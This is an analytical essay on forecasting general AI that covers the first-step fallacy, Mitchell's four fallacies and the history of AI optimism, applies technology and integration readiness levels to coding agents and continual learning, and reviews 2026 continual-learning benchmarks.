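Early machine translation is the best example of the recurring mistake, because someone in the field diagnosed it at the time. In 1954 a researcher produced a mechanical dictionary, which translated words or parts of words one after another. Progress was fast in the first year. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes, wrote that many of the people involved came to feel that a working system was "just around the corner". They had solved many problems, but those were the simplest, and "the 'few' remaining problems were the harder ones". Over the following decade, five government agencies spent about $16 million on the research. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects.

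People usually solve the easiest problems first, so a count of solved problems exaggerates how much of the work is done. Suppose a machine needs ten abilities, the easiest takes one year of work, and each of the others takes twice as long as the one before. The total is 1,023 years of work. When eight of the ten abilities exist, researchers have done 255 years of it, or about 25%. It would be true that only two abilities are missing, but three quarters of the work would remain. If all ten took equally long, 80% of the work would be done. Nobody knows how quickly the real abilities get harder, so anyone who says that one or two things are missing needs a separate argument about how hard those things are.

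Bar-Hillel called the mistake the first-step fallacy, and Dreyfus made the term well known. Dreyfus, quoted by Mitchell, describes it as the claim that researchers have been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI" from the start, which makes even a trivial advance look like progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus writes that "first step thinking has the idea of a successful last step built in", so you can only call something a first step if you already know that the path leads to the destination.

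Dreyfus saw common sense as the "unexpected obstacle" on the supposed path. Around 1970, researchers tried to write programs that understood children's stories, but the programs lacked what a four-year-old knows. The 1998 lecture gives the example of a rule about presents, roughly that a child who already has one of something won't want another. The rule fails for dollar bills, marbles and cookies, and those exceptions have exceptions too, since a child can have too many marbles and one gigantic cookie may be enough. People handle such cases without consulting a list, but a programmer who writes the rules by hand has no obvious place to stop adding exceptions.

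Researchers responded by moving to "micro-worlds", small artificial settings that didn't require common sense. This made the evidence more misleading, because a program could look impressive when its designers had deliberately left out the hard part. The computer scientist Danny Hillis recalled that when he visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, it was growing explosively and general intelligence seemed not far off. A few years later, he said, the simple demonstrations had turned out to be only simple demonstrations.

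An early success is still some evidence that an approach will work, and sometimes it does lead all the way, as when DeepMind's system went from its first point at Pong to winning whole games. But that progress took place within one game with a fixed score. The fallacy is to assume that success at the game can also be extended to general intelligence, and that we know how much more work that would take. Chess is the clearest case. Some early researchers believed that getting to the essence of great chess playing would mean reaching the core of human intellectual behaviour. A machine can now beat any human player, but that achievement alone brought general AI hardly any closer.

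### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists the first-step fallacy among four errors that make people overconfident about AI. She defines it as the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, and notes that people had described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as steps toward general intelligence.

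Another error is to assume that the tasks people find easy or hard are also easy or hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make computers perform at adult level on intelligence tests, but hard to give them the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old. His explanation was that those skills evolved over a very long time, so people use them without effort and don't notice how complicated they are. One of Mitchell's examples of the error is Andrew Ng's 2016 claim that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. An AI system's gold medal in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of general ability than a person's would be.

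She takes her third fallacy, "wishful mnemonics", from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976 he complained that programmers named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then believed the names. He suggested renaming the same code "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it implemented part of understanding. Benchmark names cause the same confusion. Machines have beaten the human score on a "reading comprehension" test by using statistical shortcuts in the questions, which doesn't show that they can read. McDermott's trick works well on lists of existing parts. If we replace "the system has memory" with "other software saves notes to a file and puts some of them back into the context window", the part may still be useful but no longer sounds finished.

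The fourth fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cites research in neuroscience, psychology and linguistics suggesting that human thought depends on the body and on emotion, and she doubts that anyone can separate pure reasoning from them. This is the least secure of the four because it rests on a disputed theory about human minds, whereas the other three describe errors in reasoning that a critic can point out whether or not thought depends on the body. Even if human intelligence does depend on a body, a machine might reach similar abilities in another way. Language models have no bodies, yet they have since become much better at conversation, which she listed in 2021 among the hardest things for machines.

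### What the critics got wrong

Dreyfus was right about the deadlines but wrong about some of the limits he saw in digital computers. In 1965 he argued that programs for these computers necessarily leave out three human abilities: awareness at the edge of attention, telling the essential from the incidental, and tolerance of ambiguity. Tolerance of ambiguity lets people use context to narrow down a sentence's meaning without first listing every possible meaning. He concluded that significant progress on tasks that need these abilities would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only model was the human brain.

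Today's language models run on digital computers and routinely handle ambiguous sentences. Mitchell, who is no enthusiast, counts translating between hundreds of languages as a task that has proved relatively easy for machines. The systems learned to do this from enormous amounts of text, without hand-written rules, a method that the programs Dreyfus examined did not use. Dreyfus had shown that one method was failing, but he drew a conclusion about all digital computers.

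Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus on this point. He thinks Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer programmed with the hand-written rules of the time, and he judges the 1965 criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. That reading is plausible for much of the report, but it is hard to reconcile with the phrase about a different sort of computer. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal, also said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, one in which many components perform each function together, which is a fair description of a neural network. Engineers later found they could simulate such a network on ordinary digital chips once the chips were fast enough.

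Other supposed limits on machines have also proved wrong. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert mocked an argument that a robot arm would probably be too slow for ping-pong if a digital computer controlled it. Robots have since played the game against people.

Progress on common sense is harder to judge. Current models would get the birthday-present example right, including its exceptions, but they still make elementary errors and misread what users want. The obstacle Dreyfus identified may be mostly gone, or it may persist in rarer, less predictable cases. Either way, a critic in 2026 who identifies a real weakness gives a reason to doubt that general AI will arrive soon. Showing that the weakness is permanent requires a further argument, and such arguments from the 1960s have a poor record.

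### How many people believed it

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI, tracked down many of the original predictions, and found that optimism about general AI was less widespread and shorter-lived than the famous predictions of it within 20 years suggest. It peaked between 1956 and 1973. After about 1973, few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as something that might arrive in the medium term, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about useful expert systems in narrow fields. A collection of published forecasts of human-level AI contains only three individual ones from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power to the level of the human brain.

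Even at its peak, optimism about AI was far from universal. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, the view that people now attribute to the field, while 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. Most early papers gave no forecast, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to publish a date. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that his picture of computers was "almost completely false". Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, was "not at all converted", and when Minsky offered bets on what machines would eventually do, he asked how long he would have to wait.

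Muehlhauser also asked what he would have believed at the time. If he had studied the question for less than 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he thinks he might well have agreed with them. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he can't know this, because he already knew how things had gone when he read the old arguments. His evidence suggests that a few prominent people were far too optimistic for about 15 years, and that later writers quoted them more often than their cautious colleagues. This weakens the popular lesson that AI experts are always 20 years too optimistic.

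### How the claims of 2026 compare

The form of the claim has hardly changed. Minsky in 1967 and Hassabis in 2026 both listed things machines could do and treated what was left as modest. Some people in both periods also said that the machine was already here. Simon announced in 1957 that machines could think, learn and create, and OpenAI's president welcomed everyone to the AGI era in September 2026. The people making these statements often needed money for the work. Patrick Winston of MIT said in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". The need for money is a reason to look for evidence from outside the companies, though it doesn't make their claims false.

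A short deadline lets us check a prediction sooner, but it is less reassuring than it may seem. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who built the geometry program, wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but in 1963 they were not doing so.

Breadth is the most important difference. The logic and checkers programs each did one kind of task, while one current model writes software, translates, solves mathematical problems and uses tools to carry out long tasks. The first-step fallacy is an inference from success on a narrow task, so it applies less directly to a system that succeeds on thousands of them. It still applies if those tasks share a limitation. If nearly all of them fit in a context window, success on them gives little evidence about a job in which the system must keep learning for months. A system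 can also have two abilities without combining them, as in Hassabis's example of Gemini recognising a chess move as a blunder and playing it anyway.

Commercial use is a weaker difference, because the 1980s had it too. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and by then the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 more in development. These systems saved money, but the industry still collapsed because they could not work outside their narrow fields. Customers pay for what a system does now, so sales are weak evidence that the same method will reach general AI. Companies now sell a single system for many kinds of work, but that is again a difference in breadth.

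Measured trends are a partly new kind of evidence for such claims. Minsky argued in 1961 that a particular IBM computer was solving problems ten times as difficult as it had two or three years earlier, but he had no agreed scale of difficulty. Moravec and Waltz had good data on computing power but none connecting it to intelligence. Researchers can now give successive models the same tasks and compare them with people. Such a record would have undermined the chess forecasts long before 1967, since by Dreyfus's account the programs had barely improved in nine years. But it covers only abilities that researchers know how to test, and the items on Hassabis's list are among the hardest to test.

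Forecasts can also be compared by whether the expected wait grows or shrinks over time. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would match and then surpass people in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved a similar forecast to about 1994, give or take ten years. His expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24. Hassabis's wait shrank during 2026 from 5–10 years to 2–3. We would expect this if the goal were getting closer, but also in a period of enthusiasm, and his estimate had moved the other way before January.

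To belong in a reference class (a set of past cases similar enough to give a starting probability), an earlier claim should concern general intelligence, give a date, and rest on a reliable quotation. This excludes the Dartmouth proposal, which promised only an advance; Rosenblatt's claim, which gave no year; Simon's ten-year predictions of 1957, which were about particular feats; and the 1970 quotation attributed to Minsky, which he denied. The Fifth Generation and Cyc are borderline, since their goals were intelligent computers and common sense. The clear cases are the predictions by Simon in 1960, Good in 1962 and Minsky in 1967. All three failed, but they were made within seven years of one another, when computers were millions of times slower than a modern phone, so they are closer to one failure with a shared cause than to three independent failures.

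Mitchell reports that in 2008 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, predicted that "Human level AI will be passed in the mid-2020s". Legg was too early by Hassabis's definition, but about right by the loosest definitions in use in 2026. Anyone counting past failures should judge Legg's forecast by the same definition as the new claim.

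## Rating the parts and the connections between them

Simon, Rosenblatt and Minsky pointed to programs that ran. They said much less about how reliably those programs worked, or how far the programs could go beyond the tasks their designers had chosen. People who build spacecraft and weapons have a similar problem when they decide whether a new sensor is good enough to design a vehicle around. They rate the maturity of the parts on one scale, and some also rate the connections between the parts on a second scale.

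### The nine levels

*Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar) reports that NASA introduced the technology readiness level (TRL) in the 1970s to judge how mature a technology is while engineers develop a complex system. The US Department of Defense began using it in 1999, and the European Commission uses a slightly adapted version. The table below follows *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC).

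| TRL | What somebody has achieved | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | observed the basic principles | published research on the principles |
| 2 | thought of an application | publications describing the use, perhaps with no proof that it works |
| 3 | experimental proof of concept | laboratory measurements on separate elements |
| 4 | made the basic components work together in a laboratory | laboratory tests of a rough combination |
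| 5 | tested the components in a realistic setting | results from a good simulation of real conditions |
| 6 | tested a prototype in a realistic setting | results for the whole prototype |
| 7 | tested a prototype in the real setting | trials in, say, a working clinic or vehicle |
| 8 | finished the system | test results for the final version |
| 9 | used the system for its real purpose | reports from actual operation |

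Each level requires evidence. For level 1, MITRE's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a guide from a non-profit that advises the US government, calls for published research with details of who did it, where and when. According to the guide, the levels also need to be used alongside expert judgment. Level 9 isn't always permanent, because general use can expose a safety flaw that forces the owner to withdraw the system and rate it again.

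The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for claims about general AI. At level 3 the components may all work separately, but only at level 4 has somebody put them together, however crudely, and shown that they work together. So a person who says that the parts of general AI exist and only need combining has described a level 3 technology, even if every part is on sale as a separate product. Current models are already past level 3 for some combinations, since one model can read a request, write a program and run it. The abilities to check are those on Hassabis's list of what is missing.

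### Projects that start with immature parts

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has reported for decades that projects with immature parts turn out worse than others, which is a reason to use these ratings. GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) found that immature technologies had been a main source of problems on weapon systems, and that leading commercial firms owed much of their success to maturing a new technology before putting it into a product. Its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) traced delays and cost increases to technologies that were less mature than GAO recommends.

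GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examined 104 of the Defense Department's most expensive weapon programs and found that some had still entered a fast-track process with immature technology, which slowed delivery of the weapons. Over several annual assessments, GAO found that almost half of the fast-track programs had started this way. It recommended that programs start with mature technologies, develop the immature ones separately, or do both. The department agreed, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026).

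This is decent evidence that a schedule tends to slip when an essential part is immature at the start. It is weaker evidence about how large the slip will be, because programs that rely on immature technology are probably more ambitious in other ways too, so the technology may not explain the whole delay. A weapon program also has a specification and a contract, while an AI company can sell whatever works now and wait for the rest. Still, GAO has had to repeat much the same warning for 27 years to experienced managers who had good reason to listen. I expect people who forecast general AI to make the same mistake. If continual learning turns out to be essential and is still immature, I expect their dates to be too early more often than too late.

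### How much the part has to do

*AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) applied the levels to AI, and the 2022 report updated its ratings and added more technologies. Rating is difficult, especially in AI, because the same technology can be a finished product for one purpose and barely a research topic for another. A robot vacuum cleaner that roams the floor is at level 9. A robot that picks up objects, cleans under them, puts them back and copes with children and pets is much less mature, though both could be called "cleaning robots". Martínez-Plumed and colleagues conclude that a TRL for machine translation, for example, is meaningless until we say how general the translation has to be.

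Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a technology, such as expert systems or speech recognition.
2. Define levels of generality for it, usually three or four, from the history of the field. Each level must include everything in the level below, so that nobody can reach a higher one by solving a different and easier problem.
3. Give each level of generality a TRL, using research papers and products as evidence. The rating is for the best team or company, on the grounds that competitors copy digital technology quickly.
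4. Ask specialists to review the ratings, and show doubts and disagreements as a range.

The review gives the ratings limited support. The 2020 report thanks 16 specialists, but 14 of them worked at the European Commission or the Universitat Politècnica de València, as the authors did. In 2022, one of the reviewers was also an author. The authors acknowledge that a larger group with a formal method for combining opinions would give more robust ratings. A difference of one level between two ratings therefore means little, but the choice of reviewers is unlikely to explain a difference of six or seven levels.

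Martínez-Plumed and colleagues plot the results on a chart, with generality along the bottom and technology readiness level (TRL) up the side. The line usually falls from left to right, because a narrow product is easier to finish than a broad one. If the line stays fairly flat at a middling level, the basic ideas probably work across the whole range, and safety, ease of use or public acceptance may be holding the technology back. If it starts at 9 and then drops to 1 or 2, the methods behind the narrow product probably don't extend to the broad one, and fundamental research may be needed. They point out that raising a benchmark score from 70% to 80% is usually a matter of time, but getting from TRL 1 to TRL 7 often takes more than incremental work.

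These are four of their charts in numbers. The ratings describe the best systems of about 2020, so they are history.

| Technology | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | 9: fixed knowledge of one field | 5–9: one field, with changing and uncertain knowledge | 1: broad knowledge and common sense |
| Learning by demonstration | 9: many examples, one field | 9: few examples, one field | 2: few examples, any field |
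| Negotiation agents | 9: similar agents, stable rules | 3–5: similar agents, complex rules | 1–3: agents with different and changing aims, including people |
| Virtual assistants | 9: set written queries in one field | 7–9: spoken queries in many fields | 1–3: open-ended conversation, learning the user's routines, acting unprompted |

All four technologies had a product at level 9, but only in a narrow version. An optimist in 2020 could have left out that limit and said that machines already reasoned, learned from demonstrations, negotiated and conversed. Lists of existing parts often contain this error, giving the name of the broad technology with the readiness level of its narrow version.

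Virtual assistants are the closest of these to general AI, because they have to combine understanding speech, storing knowledge, learning, reasoning and holding a conversation. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues traced their progress over time. In the 1990s, work on spoken assistants for many fields was mostly research on speech recognition, at levels 1 to 3. The assistants reached levels 3 to 7 in the 2000s, with Google's voice search and IBM's Watson, and levels 7 to 9 in the 2010s, after Apple released Siri. Going from early research to a product took about 20 years.

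The broadest version has since improved much faster than that record suggests. Models in 2026 can discuss almost any topic, including professional ones, and companies sell them to the public. But the top level also required an assistant to learn the user's routines, and that is close to the long-term memory that Hassabis still found missing in April 2026. The JRC had put two abilities in one level, and one of them became a product within a few years while the other remained hard. A steep drop can therefore show that something in the level needs research without showing which ability it is or how long it will take. (To be fair to the authors, they also wrote that the broad level might be changing rapidly because companies were investing so much.)

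The shape of the line also depends on where the rater puts the levels. Adding an intermediate level can turn a steep drop into a gradual slope, which is sometimes useful. Robot vacuum cleaners, for example, were an intermediate step toward a general cleaning robot, and their sales paid for further research. But a rater who wants a technology to look close can add levels until the steep drop disappears, so raters should define the levels before they rate the technology.

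### Two parts in late 2026

Coding agents and continual learning are on the same list of parts but get very different ratings. The ratings below are this report's own, based on the JRC's definitions. No panel has reviewed them, and others could reasonably set the broad ratings a level or two higher or lower.

| Part | Scope | TRL | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | narrow: a well-defined program whose success someone can test | 9 | people routinely use them to build applications |
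| Coding agents | broad: looking after a large product for months, including working out what its users need | 5–7 | good but uneven results on long tasks, and real use under human supervision |
| Continual learning | narrow: updating one kind of prediction as new data arrives | 9 | recommender systems |
| Continual learning | broad: learning any new job over months without losing old skills | 1–3 | success in games, but no known way to do it in a general model |

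A level 9 rating requires finished products that do the job in ordinary use, and coding agents now do that for narrow coding. They can still make mistakes, as can other level 9 products. Altman may have exaggerated how fast start-ups now build software, but the rating doesn't depend on speed.

The broad rating is less certain. Google already uses models to help develop their successors, and this use in a real setting supports level 7. But people oversee that work, and when they choose the task, notice a wrong turn and decide whether the result is good enough, they supply some of the abilities the rating is meant to cover. Huxiu's figures are another reason for caution, because the time a model can work alone falls to about a tenth when it has to be more reliable. So are GPT-6 Astra's low score on multi-step workflows and its successor's trouble with working out what users want. These results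 fit levels 5 and 6 better, because they come mostly from tests and not from months of independent operation.

(Benchmark scores don't translate directly into TRLs. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that scores 70%, with most of its errors on noisy pictures. It might be ready for clear pictures and useless for noisy ones. They suggest that a score should be much higher, perhaps 99%, before it justifies a level for the whole task.)

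Narrow continual learning is older than many people expect. Shops and streaming services use recommender systems that update their suggestions as customers click, buy and watch, and the JRC had already rated two versions of them at level 9. These systems learn from experience after release, but only about which items to suggest, not about other work such as accounting.

The best evidence on the broad version is Hassabis's admission in January that nobody had worked out how to do it. He wants people to believe that general AI is close, so he had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty, and his later reasons for an earlier date didn't include a solution. DeepMind's game-playing systems did build on what they had learned, and they support a rating of level 3 because they show the concept working in a simplified setting. Level 1 is the better rating if those methods turn out not to apply to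 general models at all. Notes kept by the harness don't raise the rating, because the model itself doesn't gain a skill from them.

A company could raise the rating for broad continual learning to level 5 or 6 with one good demonstration. In it, a general model would spend a simulated month in an office, do the job better at the end than at the start because of what it had learned, and keep its other skills.

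Coding agents rate 2 to 4 levels lower on the broad version than on the narrow one, and continual learning rates 6 to 8 levels lower. By the JRC's reading, coding agents mainly need more reliability, while continual learning probably needs research. Maintaining a product for months requires continually learning about its code and users, so coding agents may stay below level 9 on broad work until continual learning improves.

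### The connections

In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter spacecraft, partly because one of its technologies used metric units and another used English units. Engineers had evaluated the two separately. *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues, 2009) uses this case to argue that engineers should rate the connections as well as the parts. It also cites a 1990 study by Henderson and Clark, who found that systems often fail because people focus on the components and overlook the links between them.

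Their integration readiness level (IRL) describes how well two technologies work together:

| IRL | What the connection can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | engineers have identified an interface between the two technologies |
| 2 | they can influence each other through it |
| 3 | they can exchange data that both can interpret |
| 4 | they can check that the data received is the data sent |
| 5 | at least one of them can start, manage and end the connection |
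| 6 | they can label and translate information, including units of measurement |
| 7 | the connection meets its requirements for performance and reliability |
| 8 | it has passed tests within the whole system |
| 9 | it has worked in real operation |

Sauser and colleagues say that many failed integrations never get past level 3, because people assume that two technologies are fully integrated once they can exchange information. Sauser also reported, after applying the method, that programs tend to play down integration and so overestimate how mature they are. He was promoting his own scale, but the observation is plausible because a working part is easier to show visitors than a working connection.

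Gemini's chess playing is an example of a weak connection, since the model can write that a move is a blunder and still play it. If we treat judging moves and choosing them as two parts, the link between them looks like about level 3. It is certainly below level 7, because it doesn't reliably do what it is for.

This example also shows where the scale fits AI badly. Two devices on a spacecraft are connected by a cable or a radio link, which engineers can inspect. Inside a model, judging and choosing both use the same large set of weights, and nobody can identify an interface between them. An IRL for abilities inside one model can therefore only be a judgment about behaviour. The scale is easier to apply when a model connects to separate software, such as a harness that passes it a file of notes.

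### From parts to a system

The same group combines both scales into a system readiness level (SRL). We first divide every TRL and IRL by 9, so that they run up to 1. We count each part as perfectly connected to itself, and give two parts an IRL of 0 if the design has no connection between them. Each part then gets a score:

$$\text{SRL}_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_j \text{IRL}_{ij} \times \text{TRL}_j$$

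Here $n_i$ is the number of connections that part $i$ has, including the one to itself. The SRL of the whole system is the average of the scores. (In their 2008 version a missing connection counted as 9. Sauser and colleagues changed this to 0 in 2009 because it was pushing the results up.)

Suppose a future assistant needs language, coding and continual learning, which are at TRL 9, 9 and 3. Language and coding work well together, with an IRL of 7. Language and continual learning have an IRL of 2, and coding and continual learning have an IRL of 1. These numbers are invented, though TRL 3 is at the top of the range for broad continual learning. The middle columns show what each part adds to the score.

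| Part | TRL | From language | From coding | From continual learning | Score (total divided by 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9 | 1.000 | 0.778 | 0.074 | 0.617 |
| Coding | 9 | 0.778 | 1.000 | 0.037 | 0.605 |
| Continual learning | 3 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.333 | 0.222 |

The parts alone average 0.78, but the system scores 0.48. Sauser and colleagues link the scores to phases of a defence project. A score of 0.78 would put the assistant in system development, when engineers build and demonstrate the whole system. With 0.48, it is still in technology development, when they reduce the technical risks and decide which technologies to use. The score ranges for these phases are provisional, because the group took them from sample systems and was still checking them in the field.

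If somebody solved continual learning tomorrow, so that all three parts were at TRL 9 but the connections were unchanged, the system would rise only to 0.58, which is still in technology development. This matters for any claim that one step remains, because the new part would still have to be connected to everything else.

A larger example in the same paper, again with illustrative values, covers 20 technologies for a family of US Navy ships. The system scores 0.76. One technology has a TRL of 9, so it would look finished to someone who checked only the TRLs, but it scores 0.58 because both of its connections to other parts are at IRL 5.

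### Problems with the scales

The arithmetic has a serious flaw, because TRLs are ranks. Level 6 is more mature than level 3, but nobody has shown that it is twice as mature, or that each step takes the same amount of work. *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index* (Kujawski, 2010) quotes the Defense Department's handbook, which states that TRLs "do not indicate the difficulty in achieving the next TRL level". Adding and multiplying ranks can therefore give meaningless results, a point Kujawski developed in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* (2013).

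Suppose that it takes 20 years to get a part from level 3 to level 6 and another three years to get it to level 9. One system has parts at 9, 9 and 3, an average of 7. Another has parts at 7, 7 and 6, an average of 6.7. The first system has a slightly higher average, but it needs 23 more years of work to get every part to level 9, while the second needs less than nine years even if engineers finish one part at a time. An average can mislead in the same way for general AI, because high ratings for several parts can offset a low rating for one that nobody knows how to build.

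In Kujawski's own example, a part at TRL 6, or 0.67, scores 0.73 after engineers connect it perfectly to a part at TRL 9, which makes it look more mature than it is. A manager could also raise the assistant's score from 0.48 to 0.70 by removing both connections to continual learning, the hardest problem, and leaving that part unused.

Sauser and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They compare the SRL with a student's grade average, which also turns ranks into numbers, and they say that nobody should use it to compare different systems. Sauser also told Kujawski that the SRL had been working well for his customers. It may well help a team notice a neglected connection. But if the definition of general AI requires both fluent language and the ability to learn, fluency can't make up for an inability to learn the way a high grade in history makes up for a low one in physics.

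Kujawski suggests instead reporting the lowest TRL and the lowest IRL, or listing how many parts and connections are at each level. The assistant's result is then (3, 1), which shows that it has a very immature part and a connection that barely exists. I think this is a better summary than the SRL for general AI, at least under a definition such as Hassabis's that requires every ability. Neither gives a date, but an SRL of 0.48 is easy to misread as "about halfway".

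Changing the summary doesn't help if the ratings come from the wrong setting. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues mention driverless trains, which run on some underground lines and at airports but may not be ready for ordinary railways, where the conditions are different. A coding agent at level 9 for web applications may be at a much lower level for the software in a hospital ventilator, where errors are dangerous and the tests are harder to write. Because general AI is about the most varied use a part could have, anyone who proposes to use a listed part in it needs to rate that part again for the new use.

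Another problem is that the scale has no level for fundamental research. Level 1 is the start of applied research, when somebody has already observed the basic principles. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues say in a footnote that fundamental research might count as "TRL 0", but they don't use that level. When they rated expert systems with common sense, they found nothing like true common-sense reasoning even in research. They gave these systems level 1 but added that they probably belonged below it.

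The rating of 1–3 for broad continual learning therefore assumes that researchers already have the principle it needs. In April, Hassabis gave even odds that general AI needs another big idea. If it does, and the idea concerns continual learning, then the right rating is below 1, the lowest the scale allows.

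## Telling unfinished engineering from a missing discovery

A technology can have a low readiness level because much of the engineering remains to be done or because nobody knows how to build it. Forecasters need to know which, because more effort and money usually speed up engineering but may not speed up a discovery. Four questions help to tell the two cases apart.

1. Has anyone made the missing ability work on a small scale? One honest demonstration shows that a method exists, but it has to include the hard part, which the micro-worlds of the 1970s left out.
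2. Does the ability improve as models get bigger? If so, more of the same may be enough. A flat line is weaker evidence than it looks, because a test without partial credit can hide steady progress. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey for the think tank RAND, describe research in which seemingly sudden abilities became smooth improvements under finer scoring.
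3. Do specialists name the same gap? If they do, they have at least located a problem. If ten experts name ten gaps, there may be many, or nobody may understand what is wrong.
4. Does the list of gaps get shorter? Someone has to write it down with a date and later judge each item by its original wording. If four of six items close in two years and five new ones turn up, the list has grown to seven.

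Continual learning is the best item to try these on, because nearly everyone who thinks something is missing mentions it.

### Why new training erases old knowledge

A network stores what it has learned in weights that many tasks share. Suppose a toy network has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $w_1a + w_2b$, with both weights starting at 1. On an old task, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2, which the network gets right. On a new task, $a$ is 1, $b$ is 0 and the right answer is 3. Training on the new task raises $w_1$ to 3 but doesn't change $w_2$, which has no effect on the answer when $b$ is 0. The network now gets the new task right, but it answers 4 instead of 2 on the old one.

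Weights of 3 and −1 would handle both tasks, and training on both together would find them, but training on the new task alone gives no reason to change $w_2$. So the problem isn't necessarily that the network lacks capacity.

Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, they first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it is no less inevitable in modern language models. The article contrasts these models with the brain, where the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in patterns that overlap fairly little, while the neocortex changes more slowly.

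Developers can limit the damage by mixing old material into the new training, but that makes every update a large job. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, a March 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, describes how human experts therefore collect data and rebuild the model when it fails somewhere new, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*.

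Solving forgetting would leave another obstacle. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is losing its certification, not the computing time. Benchmark reports, safety reviews and integration tests all apply to one exact set of weights. If the weights change every night, someone has to decide after each change which of those checks still hold.

### What notes and long contexts do instead

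Instead of changing the model's weights, companies mostly have the harness add useful text to its context, such as its whole history, its own notes or retrieved passages.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much these methods help. It uses sequences of tasks in six fields, including software, disease forecasting and poker. Each sequence has a hidden pattern that a system can discover only by working through the tasks. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. An agent that learns these conventions needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

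The researchers ran each system twice, once with access to its earlier experience and once without, and calculated

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{average with experience} - \text{average without}}{\text{maximum} - \text{average without}}$$

A system that averages 0.40 out of 1 without its history and 0.55 with it gains 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%. That is roughly what the best system achieved.

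| Method | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which condenses its history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored items | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Notes by the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
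| ACE, which edits a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notes by the model | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything works better than dedicated memory systems. Their figures support this for notes and playbooks but not for Mem0, which matched the gain from keeping everything with the same model at almost the same cost. The weaknesses they describe are more informative than the ranking. Agents held on to early mistakes despite feedback, and the best system gained very little from experience on the codebase, poker and medical tasks.

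The benchmark's results could err in either direction. Its sequences are only tens of tasks long, far shorter than a job. It tested models from the first half of 2026, and those models were still at the top of Snorkel AI's leaderboard in September, so the results don't show what the strongest systems of December can do. The researchers also didn't test any method that changes the weights.

### Changing the model itself

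O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tried the simplest version of continual learning. They invented facts, such as a metal called Zorvathine that melts when cooled below −10 °C, and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on twenty of them in turn, starting each update from the weights left by the previous one. Then they asked the model about the first nineteen facts, including questions that required using a fact, such as how to make solid Zorvathine liquid.

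The final model got 1% of these questions right when training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and 46% when training used 24 varied examples per fact. The difference came from the training on later facts. In a separate experiment, the model was trained on ten more facts after the original one. It was right about the original fact 44–48% of the time when the later facts were taught with varied examples, and 8–9% of the time when they were taught with repeated statements. Varying the examples for the original fact made no clear difference.

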